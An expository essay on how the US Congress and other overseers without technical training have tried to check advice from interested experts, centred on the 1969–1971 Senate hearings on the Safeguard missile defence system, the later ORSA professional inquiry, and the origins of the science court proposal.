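# How legislatures without technical expertise have checked expert advice

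## How legislatures get technical advice and why they cannot check it

Legislatures decide whether to buy weapons, pay for reactors, fund research and regulate new technologies. These votes often depend on a technical claim, such as that an interceptor will hit its target or that a reactor is very unlikely to melt down. Few legislators have the training to test such a claim, and those who do rarely have the time. They rely on experts, many of whom work for the agency that wants the money or the company that would receive it. An interested adviser is an expert who gains or loses depending on what the decision-maker concludes. An overseer is the person or body that must act on the advice without being able to evaluate it fully. The United States Congress has the longest public record of any overseer of trying to check the advice it receives.

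Members of the US Congress have complained for decades about how they get technical advice. In 1963 George Miller, who chaired the House Committee on Science and Astronautics, told a hearing that members had to "take a great deal on faith". That August Senator Edward Bartlett introduced a bill to give Congress its own science office. He objected that committees too often got their expert advice from "the very scientists who will spend the money". Both remarks appear in the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), a history by Congress's own research staff.

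By 2006 the complaint had changed a little. Rush Holt, a physicist and congressman from New Jersey, testified that Congress had plenty of information but lacked the ability to judge how credible it was (House Committee on Science, *Scientific and Technical Advice for the U.S. Congress*, 2006). The committee's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, was less sure that advice was the problem. He thought much of the unhappiness was about what Congress decided after hearing the advice, and he warned against mistaking policy differences for ignorance. That seems right, since a member can recognise sound advice and still vote against it, for good reasons or bad, and no method of checking experts will prevent that. But Holt's problem arises earlier, when a member wants to follow sound advice and cannot tell which advice is sound.

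### Error, bias and deception

Suppose an engineer tells a committee that an interceptor destroyed its target in nine tests out of ten. The figure could be wrong because an instrument misread the results without the engineer knowing. It could be wrong because the engineer, after ten years of working on the interceptor, has come to see near misses as successes and counted every one as a kill. Or the engineer could be lying, knowing that most of the targets survived.

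A committee member hears the same sentence whether the adviser is mistaken, biased or lying, but the remedies differ. A second competent engineer who goes through the data has a good chance of catching a simple error, even if that engineer works for the same firm. Bias is harder to catch because colleagues may share it, and putting a biased adviser under oath doesn't help because the adviser is sincere. An oath may deter deliberate deception, but to prove it, a committee usually needs documents or an insider, since a witness who intends to mislead will have prepared for the obvious questions.

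Laypeople who must judge expert advice face what philosophers call the novice/expert problem. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) divides the possible approaches into assessing the issue oneself and assessing the reliability of the people testifying. The paper calls the first extremely unpromising, because the problem assumes that the novice lacks the experts' training. The best-known list of what the novice can use instead comes from Goldman's *Experts* (2001): the arguments that the rival experts make, the agreement of other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, evidence of interests and biases, and track records of past judgments. All but the first are ways of judging people rather than the claim itself.

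*Expertise and public policy*, a guide for legislators from Australia's parliamentary library, proposes five questions that closely match Goldman's list. It argues that people without technical expertise can work out which experts to believe when they cannot assess the claims themselves.

Judging the experts themselves has limits. Goldman points out that agreement among many experts may count for little if they all took their opinion from one leader. Guerrero (2016) considers the case in which every available expert may be biased or have interests that differ from the listener's. Congress is often in that position with a new weapon, because the people who know most about it tend to be those who built it. A committee that refused to hear advisers with a stake in the outcome would avoid their bias but lose much of the available knowledge. An adviser's stake is a reason to examine a claim more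 closely, but it does not show that the claim is false.

Besides a claim and its author, a legislature can examine the evidence that connects them, such as test logs, raw data, earlier drafts, and the rule used to count a success. Goldman's distinction between esoteric and exoteric statements helps explain why this can be worth a layperson's time. A novice has no personal means of knowing whether an esoteric statement, which belongs to the field of expertise, is true, but may be able to check an exoteric one, which lies outside it. Whether a radar can distinguish a warhead from a decoy is an esoteric question, but a staff lawyer who has the range log can find out in an afternoon whether it records fourteen firings when the contractor's summary lists ten, which is an exoteric one.

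An evidence audit is a check of this kind. It examines whether the records support a claim, without redoing the technical work. Replication tests the claim directly by having independent people repeat the experiment. An audit also differs from looking into an adviser's finances or past predictions. If an audit finds that the records fail to support a claim, the claim may still be true. An audit can also find no problems when the records are complete but the theory behind them is wrong.

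### Where Congress gets its advice

Executive agencies are Congress's largest single source of technical advice. They run the programmes, hold the data, and want Congress to pay for the work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), the Office of Management and Budget, part of the Executive Office of the President, reviews agencies' draft testimony before Congress hears it. Officials there and in the White House decide which agency views to accept or discard, and Congress typically cannot see those deliberations. A committee may therefore hear one confident view of a weapon even if the agency's engineers disagreed about it. Agencies do sometimes approach members or committee staff informally, so some views reach Congress without this review.

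Contractors know their products in detail and profit from favourable votes. Think tanks, professional societies and interest groups supply a great deal more advice. Bart Gordon, the senior Democrat at the 2006 hearing of the House Committee on Science, said much of what Congress received came from advocates "selling their points of view".

The National Academy of Sciences has less of a financial stake in the advice it gives. Congress chartered it in 1863 to investigate and report on scientific questions whenever a government department asked. The charter allows it to recover its expenses but not to charge a fee. It remains a private nonprofit body, together with its sister academies and their operating arm, the National Research Council.

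Congress has also set up four agencies of its own to provide information and analysis:

- The Congressional Research Service (CRS) gives members and committees confidential, nonpartisan analysis on request, but it makes no policy recommendations and may not conduct audits or field investigations.
- The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which bore the name General Accounting Office until 2004, audits federal programmes, mostly at Congress's request, and has statutory authority to obtain information from agencies and investigate them.
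- The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates the cost of nearly every bill that a committee approves and may obtain data directly from executive departments.
- The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress created in 1972 and stopped funding in 1995, wrote technology assessments for committees, meaning studies of what a technology can do, its likely effects and the policy options, once a bipartisan board of members had approved them.

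On paper, GAO has the strongest powers for an evidence audit. CRS has the widest reach among members but the weakest means of checking what an agency tells it. In practice, all three surviving agencies have trouble getting data from the executive branch. *Congress's Policy Support Agencies* (2021), an account of a House hearing published by the advocacy group Demand Progress, reports the CRS director's testimony that CRS files freedom-of-information requests, the same slow procedure open to any citizen.

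Demand Progress also argues that the agencies, CRS above all, have become cautious because they depend on Congress for annual funding, and an accurate report can anger the people who set their budgets. The group campaigns to reform these agencies, so it is not a neutral source, but it can cite former CRS analysts who made similar complaints. If they are right, Congress's own agencies also have a stake in the advice they give. Unlike a contractor, they may not gain from any particular weapon or reactor, but they can still suffer for saying something unwelcome.

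Committee staff supply some of the missing expertise. At a 2019 hearing, published as the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Experts Needed* (2020), chairwoman Eddie Bernice Johnson said that many of the committee's staff had doctorates and helped other offices across the House. She did not consider them a replacement for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The senior Republican, Frank Lucas, agreed that they could not provide the analysis that every member needed.

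### Hearings and the choice of witnesses

Committee hearings are the part of this advice that outsiders can see. The chair calls the hearing and decides whom to invite. Committees commonly require a written statement in advance, and the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) lists this requirement among the matters that House committees decide for themselves. After the witnesses speak, members question them. The Congressional Research Service's *Hearings in the House of Representatives* explains that in the House each member has five minutes with each witness, although a committee may allow longer questioning by members or staff. Staff may draft further questions afterwards.

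Five minutes is little time to test a technical claim. A member who gets an evasive answer may manage one or two follow-ups before the turn passes to a colleague with a different subject. Letting staff question witnesses at length could matter more than it appears to, since a staff member who has read the underlying documents can stay with one point until it is settled.

The chair's control of the witness list has one formal limit in the House. Since the Legislative Reorganization Act of 1970, a committee's minority-party members have had the right to call their own witnesses on at least one day of any hearing. They rarely invoke it. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025) explains that the majority usually agrees to invite some minority witnesses because the minority could otherwise demand an extra day. Even then, the chair sets the date and decides whether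 witnesses appear singly or in panels and whether to swear them in. The right also belongs to a party, so if both parties favour a weapon, nobody on the committee has much reason to call a physicist who thinks it will fail. No House rule guarantees an adversarial hearing, in which experts with opposing conclusions testify and face questions.

*How Are Politicians Informed*, by the political scientists Ban, Park and You, contains the fullest data on who testifies, covering 755,540 witness appearances at 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018. They sorted the witnesses whose affiliation they could establish into 18 types, and the eight largest make up about 86 percent of the total.

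| Witness's affiliation | Share of witnesses (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Federal executive agencies | 25.0 |
| State and local government | 10.6 |
| Congress, including its support agencies | 9.8 |
| Membership associations | 9.4 |
| Corporations | 8.9 |
| Think tanks and universities | 8.5 |
| Nonprofit organisations | 7.5 |
| Trade associations | 6.5 |
| All other types | 13.9 |

Executive officials outnumber witnesses from think tanks and universities by about three to one, and they dominate on the House Armed Services Committee. Ban and colleagues also measured how analytical testimony was in House transcripts from 1997 to 2016, by calculating the share of each witness's words that were associated with reasoning and information-seeking. Officials and researchers scored highest, and private citizens and religious groups lowest. The gap is modest. In testimony of average length, about 1,900 words,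 an official would use about 32 more such words than a private citizen. The measure captures analytical vocabulary but not whether the analysis is correct, so a biased cost estimate full of figures would still score well.

Politics also affects who testifies. When the president's party does not control the House, the share of witnesses at legislative hearings who are executive officials falls by 2.6 percentage points, and the share from think tanks and universities rises by about 2 points. Ban and colleagues interpret this as committees limiting the influence of an opposing administration and looking elsewhere for expertise. A committee therefore seems more likely to seek a second source when it already distrusts the first, which is a poor safeguard when the majority and the president want the same programme. Officials and researchers also appear more often at exploratory hearings, before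 there is a text to vote on, than at hearings on a specific bill, where unions, trade associations and membership groups make up a larger share of witnesses.

Outside help also affects which witnesses committees call. After OTA closed, the share of research witnesses fell by at least 24 percent, relative to other committees, at the two House committees that had relied on OTA most. Ban and colleagues favour the explanation that committees need expert staff to find expert witnesses.

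A committee tends to vouch for the experts it has chosen by citing their experience. *Hearings on the Hill*, by Ban, Park and You, describes one example, a Senate health committee hearing on March 3, 2020, in the first weeks of the coronavirus pandemic. All four witnesses were senior federal health officials. The chairman, Lamar Alexander, went through their professional backgrounds and gave that experience as the reason to expect accurate information from them, which was sensible but based entirely on who the witnesses were.

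The same book quotes Senator Richard Blumenthal at a 2023 hearing on artificial intelligence, saying that proposals in a planned regulatory framework could be tied to specific comments by Sam Altman and other witnesses. Altman runs OpenAI, one of the companies the framework would regulate, so he had a stake in the rules even if his advice was excellent.

### Comparing one case with another

Congress and its staff have sometimes gone further and tried to find out whether the advice they had heard was sound. To compare those attempts, we need to ask the same questions about each: what the adviser claimed, who stood to gain if the legislature believed it, what the lay party examined (the claim, the evidence trail or the author), what it found, and whether later events confirmed the finding.

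It is easy to judge expert advice without comparing it with what happened afterwards. Blair (2021), in *Toward More Effective Science and Technology Advice for Congress*, judges advisory bodies by whether their work is authoritative, objective, independent, relevant, useful and timely. Blair helped to run OTA and later worked for the National Academies, and these are reasonable aims for an adviser, but they don't include that comparison. Without it, nobody can tell whether a committee caught a biased expert or preferred a different biased expert. Sometimes the comparison is impossible, because Congress cancelled the weapon or no enemy ever attacked it. In those cases, one can only judge whether the check found a real flaw in the argument that Congress heard.

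## The Senate hearings on missile defence, 1969–1971

On March 14, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced Safeguard, an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system that would use nuclear-armed interceptors to destroy incoming missiles. The full plan had twelve sites. Long-range Spartan interceptors would try to hit warheads above the atmosphere, and at some sites faster, short-range Sprints would target any that got through. The first two sites, in Montana and North Dakota, would protect land-based Minuteman nuclear missiles, which the United States relied on, along with bombers and submarines, to strike back after a Soviet attack. Later sites would add a thin defence of the whole country against a small Chinese attack or an accidental launch.

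Safeguard's supporters disagreed about which of these jobs mattered most. Spinardi (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard*, found in Nixon's archives that the president wanted to stress protection of the population, while the Defense Department cared much more about Minuteman. Safeguard used much the same hardware as Sentinel, which the Johnson administration had designed to defend against China and planned to install near large cities. Residents objected to having nuclear warheads nearby. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, halted Sentinel in February 1969, and Nixon announced Safeguard five weeks later with a new main purpose.

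To judge Safeguard for themselves, senators would have had to know how many missiles the Soviet Union would own in the mid-1970s, how accurate they would be, and how well American radars would work among nuclear explosions. Some of the relevant intelligence was secret, and nobody had data from a nuclear war. The biochemist Paul Doty, who leaned towards the system's opponents, thought the long quarrel over missile defence had left no neutral experts for the Senate to consult. His paper *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?* (1972) traces that quarrel to 1959, when the Defense Department gave the Army responsibility for missile defence and so committed many able officers to building a system.

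### Opposed witnesses

In 1968 the Senate Armed Services Committee held hearings on the Johnson administration's proposals and called no witnesses who opposed them. According to *Advising or Legitimizing*, a history sharply critical of how officials used scientists in this debate, this was the committee's usual practice at the time. J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, responded by setting up a special subcommittee under Albert Gore Sr. of Tennessee.

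Gore's hearings opened in March 1969, before Nixon had announced his decision. The first witnesses included the physicist Hans Bethe; two former presidential science advisers, James Killian and George Kistiakowsky; and Herbert York, who had run research and engineering at the Defense Department. All opposed the Johnson administration's system, arguing that even Chinese missiles could easily penetrate it, that it was unnecessary, and that building it could start a new arms race. The debate gradually focused on the technical argument, partly because opponents hoped it would persuade senators of every political view.

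These critics had held official posts and knew the secret programmes, so officials could not easily dismiss them as uninformed. Fulbright was not neutral, since he told Laird he doubted the system was much good. But his subcommittee also heard Laird, his deputy and scientists whom Laird recommended, so its sessions were close to an adversarial hearing. By April the Armed Services Committee was also hearing both sides.

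### Whom the officials had consulted

Officials had already used scientists' names selectively. When Robert McNamara, Johnson's defence secretary, announced the light Sentinel system in 1967, he cited seven eminent past and present government scientists who had advised against a heavy defence against Soviet missiles. He did not mention that all but one had also opposed Sentinel.

On March 21, 1969, Laird appeared before Gore's subcommittee to present Safeguard. Fulbright interrupted to say that nearly every witness from outside the Pentagon thought it was not much good. Laird said he hoped the senators would also listen to other scientists outside the Pentagon. Fulbright asked whether any of them neither worked for Laird nor held defence contracts, and Laird offered to send a list.

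The list had eight names, and Gore invited four of them. Detlev Bronk, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, asked to be excused because his opinions "would be dangerously unqualified". The other three testified:

- Edward Teller, the physicist popularly known as the father of the hydrogen bomb, was associate director of the government's nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore.
- Eugene Wigner was a Nobel Prize-winning physicist at Princeton.
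- Gordon MacDonald, of the University of California at Santa Barbara, sat on the Defense Science Board, which advised the Pentagon, and on the President's Science Advisory Committee.

According to *Advising or Legitimizing*, Teller, Wigner and MacDonald did not try to rebut the technical objections to Safeguard. Teller and Wigner supported it as a step towards a heavy defence of the American population, which Nixon had specifically rejected when he announced the system. MacDonald would accept a very limited deployment if the government committed to developing a system that could actually protect Minuteman. Gore told him that his conclusion was very similar to that of Donald Hornig, Johnson's former science adviser, who had just testified against deployment.

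The senators could test Laird's claim without understanding radar. They asked for names, invited those people and checked whether they said what Laird had implied. His claim had some support, since three scientists came and backed deployment. But two of them wanted Safeguard for a purpose the president had disowned, and the third wanted a better system. Two of the three also had official ties that Fulbright's question had been meant to exclude.

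Meanwhile, the White House was looking for friendly scientists. Spinardi quotes a memo of April 14, 1969, from Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, which listed more scientists "who probably favor the ABM" under a title describing them as having unbiased views.

Laird's deputy, David Packard, testified five days after Laird. He had directed the two-month review that led to Safeguard, and Fulbright asked who had taken part. Packard answered that the review had used the department's staff and its usual scientific advisers, and that he had also talked to some scientists on his own, including people with no connection to the Pentagon. Asked for names, he named only the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, director of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, and promised a list of the others.

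Panofsky appeared before the subcommittee two days later. He said he had not advised any branch of the government on the decision, although he had talked informally with Packard a few weeks before it. When Gore questioned him about that conversation, Panofsky said that they had met by accident at the airport and talked for about half an hour. He then explained at length why he thought the decision unwise on engineering, economic and arms control grounds.

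Packard's statement was literally true, because he had talked to Panofsky. But it was misleading, because Fulbright had asked who took part in a review, and Packard cited a man he had talked to only by chance and who turned out to oppose the result. Two questions about when and where they had talked were enough to reveal this.

The promised list of outside consultants was titled as a list of people whom John Foster, the Defense Department's director of research and engineering, had consulted. It included the members of the President's Science Advisory Committee and the Defense Science Board. Fulbright asked in writing when they had been consulted. The replies showed that Foster had consulted the president's committee three days after Nixon announced Safeguard, and that nobody had consulted the Defense Science Board during the review. Richard Garwin, a physicist who belonged to both bodies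 in 1969, later gave the same date for Foster's meeting with the president's committee. However, Spinardi found that Nixon's science adviser had passed on the committee's doubts before the decision, on March 11, and Nixon dismissed them.

These exchanges embarrassed the administration but did not stop Safeguard. In March a White House adviser had expected the administration to lose in the Senate by 58 votes to 42. Nixon lobbied hard, and on August 6, 1969, the closest vote ended in a 50–50 tie, which Vice-President Spiro Agnew broke in the system's favour. The administration therefore gained support during the hearings. The close result was still a shock, because Congress had tended to vote more money for missile defence than presidents would spend.

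The third exchange came in June 1970, when the administration wanted money for more sites. Fulbright reminded Foster that every former presidential science adviser opposed the expansion. He also listed weapons that had cost billions more than the Pentagon had promised or had fallen far short of their specifications. He said he did not see how Foster could be so confident given that record.

Foster replied that he had convened a panel of scientists to review the programme before Laird made his recommendation. He said he had deliberately chosen both opponents and supporters, and recalled that most were opponents. He had told them to put politics aside and consider only whether the equipment would do the Defense Department's job. He testified that the panel had reported that it would.

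The answer seemed strong because a panel with a majority of opponents, confined to a technical question, had apparently found in the system's favour. But when the senators asked who had served on the panel, Foster could remember only some of the names, including the physicists Sidney Drell and Marvin Goldberger. The senators also asked for the report and learned that it was confidential.

Both physicists wrote to Gore. Goldberger denied that the panel had supported the Defense Department's arguments for the next phase, and Drell wrote that Foster's remarks "indicate that we made recommendations that in fact we did not make". Gore invited them to testify. Goldberger called the deployment "spherically senseless", meaning that it made no sense however one looked at it. Drell told the subcommittee that Safeguard did not address the threats the Pentagon itself had described.

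The department released the report a month later. It was named after the panel's chairman, Lawrence O'Neill, whose research institute was an ABM contractor. The panel believed that a more cost-effective system than the proposed phase of Safeguard could defend Minuteman. It reported no consensus on defending the population against China. In the first finding, the panel did not say that Safeguard would fail, so Foster may have thought his summary fair in a narrow sense. But the finding was clearly not an endorsement, as senators could see once they had the text.

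### How many Minuteman missiles would survive

The technical dispute was harder to resolve. The United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos. The Soviet Union had about 1,000 SS-11 missiles, which were too inaccurate to destroy a silo, and a smaller number of large SS-9s. The administration suggested that the Soviet Union might have 420 SS-9s by the mid-1970s, each carrying three warheads that could strike separate targets. That would be 1,260 warheads against 1,000 silos.

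Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician turned strategist at the University of Chicago, was Safeguard's leading supporter outside government. He estimated that about 5 percent of the Minuteman force, or roughly 50 missiles, would survive a Soviet first strike. George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a former Pentagon research official, estimated that at least 25 percent, or roughly 250 missiles, would survive.

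Much of the argument concerned how the attacker could compensate for its own missile failures. Some missiles would break down before or during flight, and only 260 of the 1,260 warheads were spare. "Reprogramming" meant detecting which missiles had failed and quickly sending others to the failed missiles' targets.

A simplified calculation shows why replacing failed missiles matters. Suppose one SS-9 in five fails, a rate chosen only for illustration. Suppose also that a warhead that arrives has a 95 percent chance of destroying its silo, the figure Doty attributes to Wohlstetter. Then 336 missiles work and deliver 1,008 warheads. If the attacker can replace every failure, each silo receives a working warhead and about 50 silos, or 5 percent, survive.

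Without reprogramming, the attacker has to assign every warhead in advance. It can aim one at each silo and a second at 260 of them. Each warhead now has a 76 percent chance of success (0.8 × 0.95), which leaves its target a 24 percent chance of survival. The expected number of surviving silos is then:

740 × 0.24 + 260 × 0.24² ≈ 193

Removing only the attacker's ability to replace failed missiles raises the share of silos that survive from 5 percent to about 19 percent. Somewhat less accurate warheads or somewhat stronger silos would raise it to 25 percent. Doty remarked that the calculation required only high school mathematics, and that the two men would have reached the same answer from the same assumptions. Panofsky had told the Armed Services Committee much the same in 1969, tracing the differences to the accuracy of Soviet warheads, the hardness of the silos and the way the attacker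 chose its targets.

Rathjens named reprogramming as the major difference between his estimate and Wohlstetter's. Two of Wohlstetter's defenders, Amoretta Hoeber and David McGarvey, denied this in one of the nineteen letters that the journal *Operations Research* printed as *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972). They pointed out that Wohlstetter had also done the calculation with smaller, more numerous warheads and no reprogramming, and had got essentially the same result. They wrote that the opponents had never addressed this calculation. If they were right, reprogramming mattered less than the opponents claimed, but the result still depended on an assumption about how many smaller warheads an SS-9 would carry.

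Nobody could show whether the Soviet Union would rely on reprogramming. Wohlstetter testified that there were well-known methods of replacing a very large proportion of failures. Rathjens answered that he knew of no reason to think the Soviet Union used such a method, and that he did not believe the United States did. Garwin thought reprogramming was feasible in principle but difficult, because the attacker might have to compute hundreds of new flight paths within seconds. He noted that a similar proposal for Minuteman had failed in the United States. He thought a cautious Soviet planner would aim two warheads at every silo, which would take 2,000 warheads.

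Agreement on how many Minuteman missiles would survive an attack would not have settled whether the Senate should fund Safeguard. Doty observed that Safeguard's supporters argued mostly about whether Minuteman was in danger, while its opponents argued mostly about whether Safeguard would help. Rathjens conceded that Minuteman would become vulnerable at some point in the 1970s, but he thought Safeguard would do very little to protect it.

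The opponents' argument was roughly that Safeguard would help only if the Soviet Union built an intermediate number of SS-9s. If it built few, enough Minutemen would survive without a defence. If it built many, it could exhaust the interceptors or destroy the few large radars that the system needed to work. The opponents saw no reason for the Soviet Union to stop at an intermediate number. Doty added that the usual figure of about 500 SS-9s happened to be the one that made the best case for the system.

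Hoeber and McGarvey replied that the United States could expand its defence as the threat grew, and that it was therefore wrong to compare a fixed Safeguard with a growing Soviet force. They also said the critics were inconsistent, assuming crude Soviet missiles when discussing the danger to Minuteman but advanced ones when discussing how easily an attack could overwhelm Safeguard. The second point has some force, because the argument that the Soviet Union probably wouldn't master a difficult technique fits poorly with the argument that it could readily add many more warheads to its missiles. Still, the administration was asking for money to deploy a particular system, and it was reasonable to ask what that system would achieve.

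### A professional society judges the witnesses

On November 8, 1969, three months after the vote, Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) to consider the professional conduct of the debate. Operations research, which grew out of military work in the Second World War, uses mathematical analysis to guide decisions. Wohlstetter belonged to the society, but the three men he accused of misconduct, Rathjens and his MIT colleagues Jerome Wiesner and Steven Weinberg, did not.

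ORSA's governing council took up the request and appointed a committee of six. The three MIT scientists refused to take part in an inquiry by a society that included their chief opponent but not them. The committee went ahead without them, working from testimony, newspaper letters and a book that Wiesner had co-edited. It concentrated on whether Minuteman and the bomber force were vulnerable. It compared witnesses' statements with the sources they cited and examined how they had reached their figures.

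The society published the committee's report in September 1971. It began with a short set of guidelines for analysts, followed by appendices, the longest of which covered the ABM debate in 63 pages. The columnist Joseph Alsop, who admired the report, quoted its main findings in an article that a senator later placed in the Congressional Record's *The ABM Issue and the Security of the Nation* (1971). The committee called the opponents' analyses "often inappropriate, misleading" and faulted them for confusing the roles of analyst and advocate. It found that Rathjens had left out data that would have weakened his case, and that Wiesner and Weinberg had claimed official standing for calculations that had none.

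Some of this was an audit of the evidence, and it found mistakes. Rathjens admitted that he had been wrong to say Wohlstetter assumed the Soviet Union could replace every failed missile. Wohlstetter had allowed for 15 percent of failures going unreplaced. Hoeber and McGarvey drew attention to two other mistakes that seem more serious. The MIT scientists had counted the cost of all twelve Safeguard sites as the cost of defending Minuteman, although most of the sites had other purposes. Wiesner had also said publicly that he had used the Pentagon's official figure for a warhead's chance of destroying a silo and that Foster had not, which was wrong according to the committee.

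Other findings were petty. Howard Margolis, an analyst who had written a long study of the debate in 1969, complained that the committee devoted pages to whether Rathjens had misread a chart. The committee did not mention that the supposed error had no effect on the estimate Rathjens gave the Senate. Margolis also thought Rathjens had at first overstated how safe Minuteman was. But Rathjens had publicly retreated from that impression two months before the vote, and the committee left this out as well. Margolis's comments appear in *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971), a Federation of American Scientists newsletter issue that took the opponents' side. The federation's chairman, Goldberger, was a prominent critic of Safeguard, though none of the findings were against him.

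The council approved publication by eight votes to five. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that two of the eight had helped to draft the report. It also objected to a committee member, Howard Berger, who had been a Defense Department official during the debate and had once lost a position under Rathjens. According to Alsop, Berger rejected Rathjens's accusation that he held a personal grudge.

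In a minority statement, the five dissenters argued that a professional society should not take on the "quasi-judicial function" of investigating individuals. The committee could not compel evidence, lacked full access to the facts and had worked without ground rules, and the people it was investigating had declined to participate. The dissenters also thought independent referees should have reviewed the report, as they would an ordinary paper.

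Hugh Miser, who edited the journal, answered many of these complaints in *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research*. The society's charter charged it with maintaining professional standards. It had invited the MIT scientists to take part at the start, and four months before publication it sent a draft to everyone the findings significantly concerned and offered to print their replies. The report had received more review than a normal article, including one independent review. Miser also noted that the minority had not challenged any of the committee's substantive findings, and insisted that nobody else had yet shown one to be wrong.

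Paul Gottfried, another correspondent, made the best case for holding an inquiry at all. He argued that scientists who rely on their professional reputation before Congress are obliged to behave professionally. Ordinary scientific publishing can keep arguments between specialists in check, but nobody referees congressional testimony or letters to *The New York Times*. The public would see a critique by one individual as just another attack in the dispute. Gottfried therefore thought the profession itself had to judge these scientists' conduct, whether or not they belonged to the society.

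This is a reasonable argument for some kind of peer judgment, but it doesn't show that ORSA was the right body to provide it or chose the right questions. Garwin disputed both points in a letter to the journal. He compared the inquiry to a court that could damage careers but had no fixed jurisdiction, rules or safeguards. He also complained that the committee had concentrated on Minuteman's vulnerability when Congress had to decide whether Safeguard would protect it. The report did criticise the administration, in less than two pages, for avoiding the question of how easily an enemy could counter the defence.

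Garwin objected most strongly to the committee's rule for future debates. The rule would require supporters of a weapon to describe one reasonable set of future circumstances in which it was desirable, and opponents to show that it was undesirable in every such set. Almost any weapon would pass this test. Garwin compared the rule to buying car insurance because an accident is possible, without asking about the price or the odds.

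Hoeber and McGarvey defended the report as sound in nearly every detail. They also checked Garwin's claim that he had not figured publicly in the Safeguard controversy. They noted that he had publicly opposed Sentinel and had circulated a letter to senators against Safeguard in 1969. This check, like the senators' questions to Packard, required no knowledge of physics. It gives readers reason to treat Garwin as a participant in the controversy, but it doesn't show whether his objections to the report were right.

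People's reactions to the report mostly matched their opinions of the weapon. Of the people Doty knew who understood the technical questions, every opponent of missile defence criticised the report and every supporter but one approved of it. The White House was delighted, and Donald Rumsfeld, then an adviser to Nixon, wrote to ORSA's president, Robert Machol, that the society had performed "a magnificent service" and suggested that follow-up might get it into the weekly magazines.

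Doty also described a group with no fixed position, who were experienced in policy but unfamiliar with the details of missile defence. After reading the report carefully, they concluded that it made a strong case against the scientists it criticised. This is worrying if professional societies are to judge experts on the public's behalf. These readers could follow the charges about misread charts and omitted data, but they had no easy way to see that the inquiry had set aside most of the opponents' argument. That omission could mislead them even if the report was accurate about each error it listed.

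The guidelines were better received, and even some critics of the inquiry found them sensible, but they did not lead to a lasting system of professional discipline. *Model World*, written after a 1994 book on the subject, complained that ORSA still had no code of ethics.

### The assumptions nobody could check

Fulbright and Gore got clear answers when they asked whom officials had consulted, when, and what those people had concluded, because the people were alive and willing to testify and the O'Neill panel had written its conclusions down. The senators could not learn from any witness or document what the Soviet Union would build by 1975. ORSA's committee had more time and mathematical skill than the senators, but it could not know this either.

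Philip Morse, ORSA's first president, thought this should have settled who was entitled to judge. He had directed the Navy's operations research in the Second World War, when designers' estimates of their weapons' effectiveness were usually about three times too high. Battle data could correct such errors in wartime, but he wrote in his letter to the journal that peacetime assumptions had to rest on experience and judgment. Members of Congress, he argued, could assess the witnesses' experience and realism as well as any technical expert.

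That is encouraging for legislators, perhaps too encouraging. Morse preferred the judgment of former presidential science advisers, most of whom were on one side, but senators who preferred the generals could also say they were trusting experience.

The archives that Spinardi examined support the opponents' argument that Safeguard was inadequate. Nine days before Nixon announced the system, Kissinger told him that the administration could claim it would be effective only against very limited attacks on Minuteman, surprise attacks on bombers, accidental launches and early Chinese attacks. In early 1970 Kissinger reported an Army analysis in which Safeguard's first phase saved only 20 Minuteman missiles from an all-out attack. That April, Bell Laboratories, the prime contractor, warned that the system would meet its specifications but contribute very little to its military missions.

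The Army's doubts call for some caution, because it was promoting a different design for defending silos and so had a reason to criticize the existing one. Bell's warning is harder to discount, since a contractor rarely gains by criticizing its own product. If Gore's subcommittee had obtained these documents, it could have confronted Foster with the builders' own opinion.

No Soviet attack ever tested the estimates of how many Minuteman missiles would survive one, so nobody can say whether 5 percent or 25 percent was closer. By late 1971 Rathjens had raised his estimate, because he thought it even less likely that the Soviet Union could equip all its SS-9s with effective multiple warheads by the mid-1970s. The Army declared a single Safeguard site, in North Dakota, fully operational in September 1975, and Congress voted almost immediately to shut it down. Spinardi puts the spending by then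 at more than $30 billion in 2010 dollars. A 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union had already restricted such defences, so the closure does not prove that the critics were right about the engineering. In the 1980s, missile defence again raised the difficulty of judging an untested system.

Machol (1982), in *The ORSA Guidelines Report*, considered the debate salutary because it gave the technological arguments their first full public airing. To keep that benefit and reduce the confusion, Doty proposed that each congressional committee hire a small, balanced panel of respected scientists, who would stay out of public argument on the subjects before the committee. The panel would help choose witnesses and question them at the hearing, where its members could recognise evasive answers. It would also demand written answers where needed and give the committee a summary.

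His plan needed scientists whom both sides would accept, but he said himself that the ABM debate had left none who were neutral. He still preferred it to courtroom procedure, which he thought would force legislators to master technical details as a judge must and would drive the two sides further apart. Supporters of a science court, a proposed tribunal for such disputes, hoped to spare legislators the technical details by using scientists as judges.

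## The science court proposal and the Minnesota power line dispute

Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist at the Avco Everett Research Laboratory, proposed such a tribunal to a House subcommittee in March 1967 and published the idea in *Science* the same year. He was concerned with what he called mixed decisions, in which a government has to settle a scientific question and a political or moral one together, often before scientists agree. Governments usually gave the scientific question to an advisory committee, but Kantrowitz objected that committee members had often made up their minds in advance and were not publicly accountable. According to *Science Court* (Jurs 2010), he wanted to separate the facts from the politics and the judges from the advocates, and to publish the result.

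The article attracted little attention, but interest grew in the 1970s, partly because of the missile defence hearings. By the mid-1970s, *The New York Times* was running rival advertisements, some listing hundreds of scientists for nuclear power and others listing hundreds against it. Mazur (1993) recalls in *The Science Court* that technical experts had come to seem no more reliable to him than psychiatric witnesses in court.

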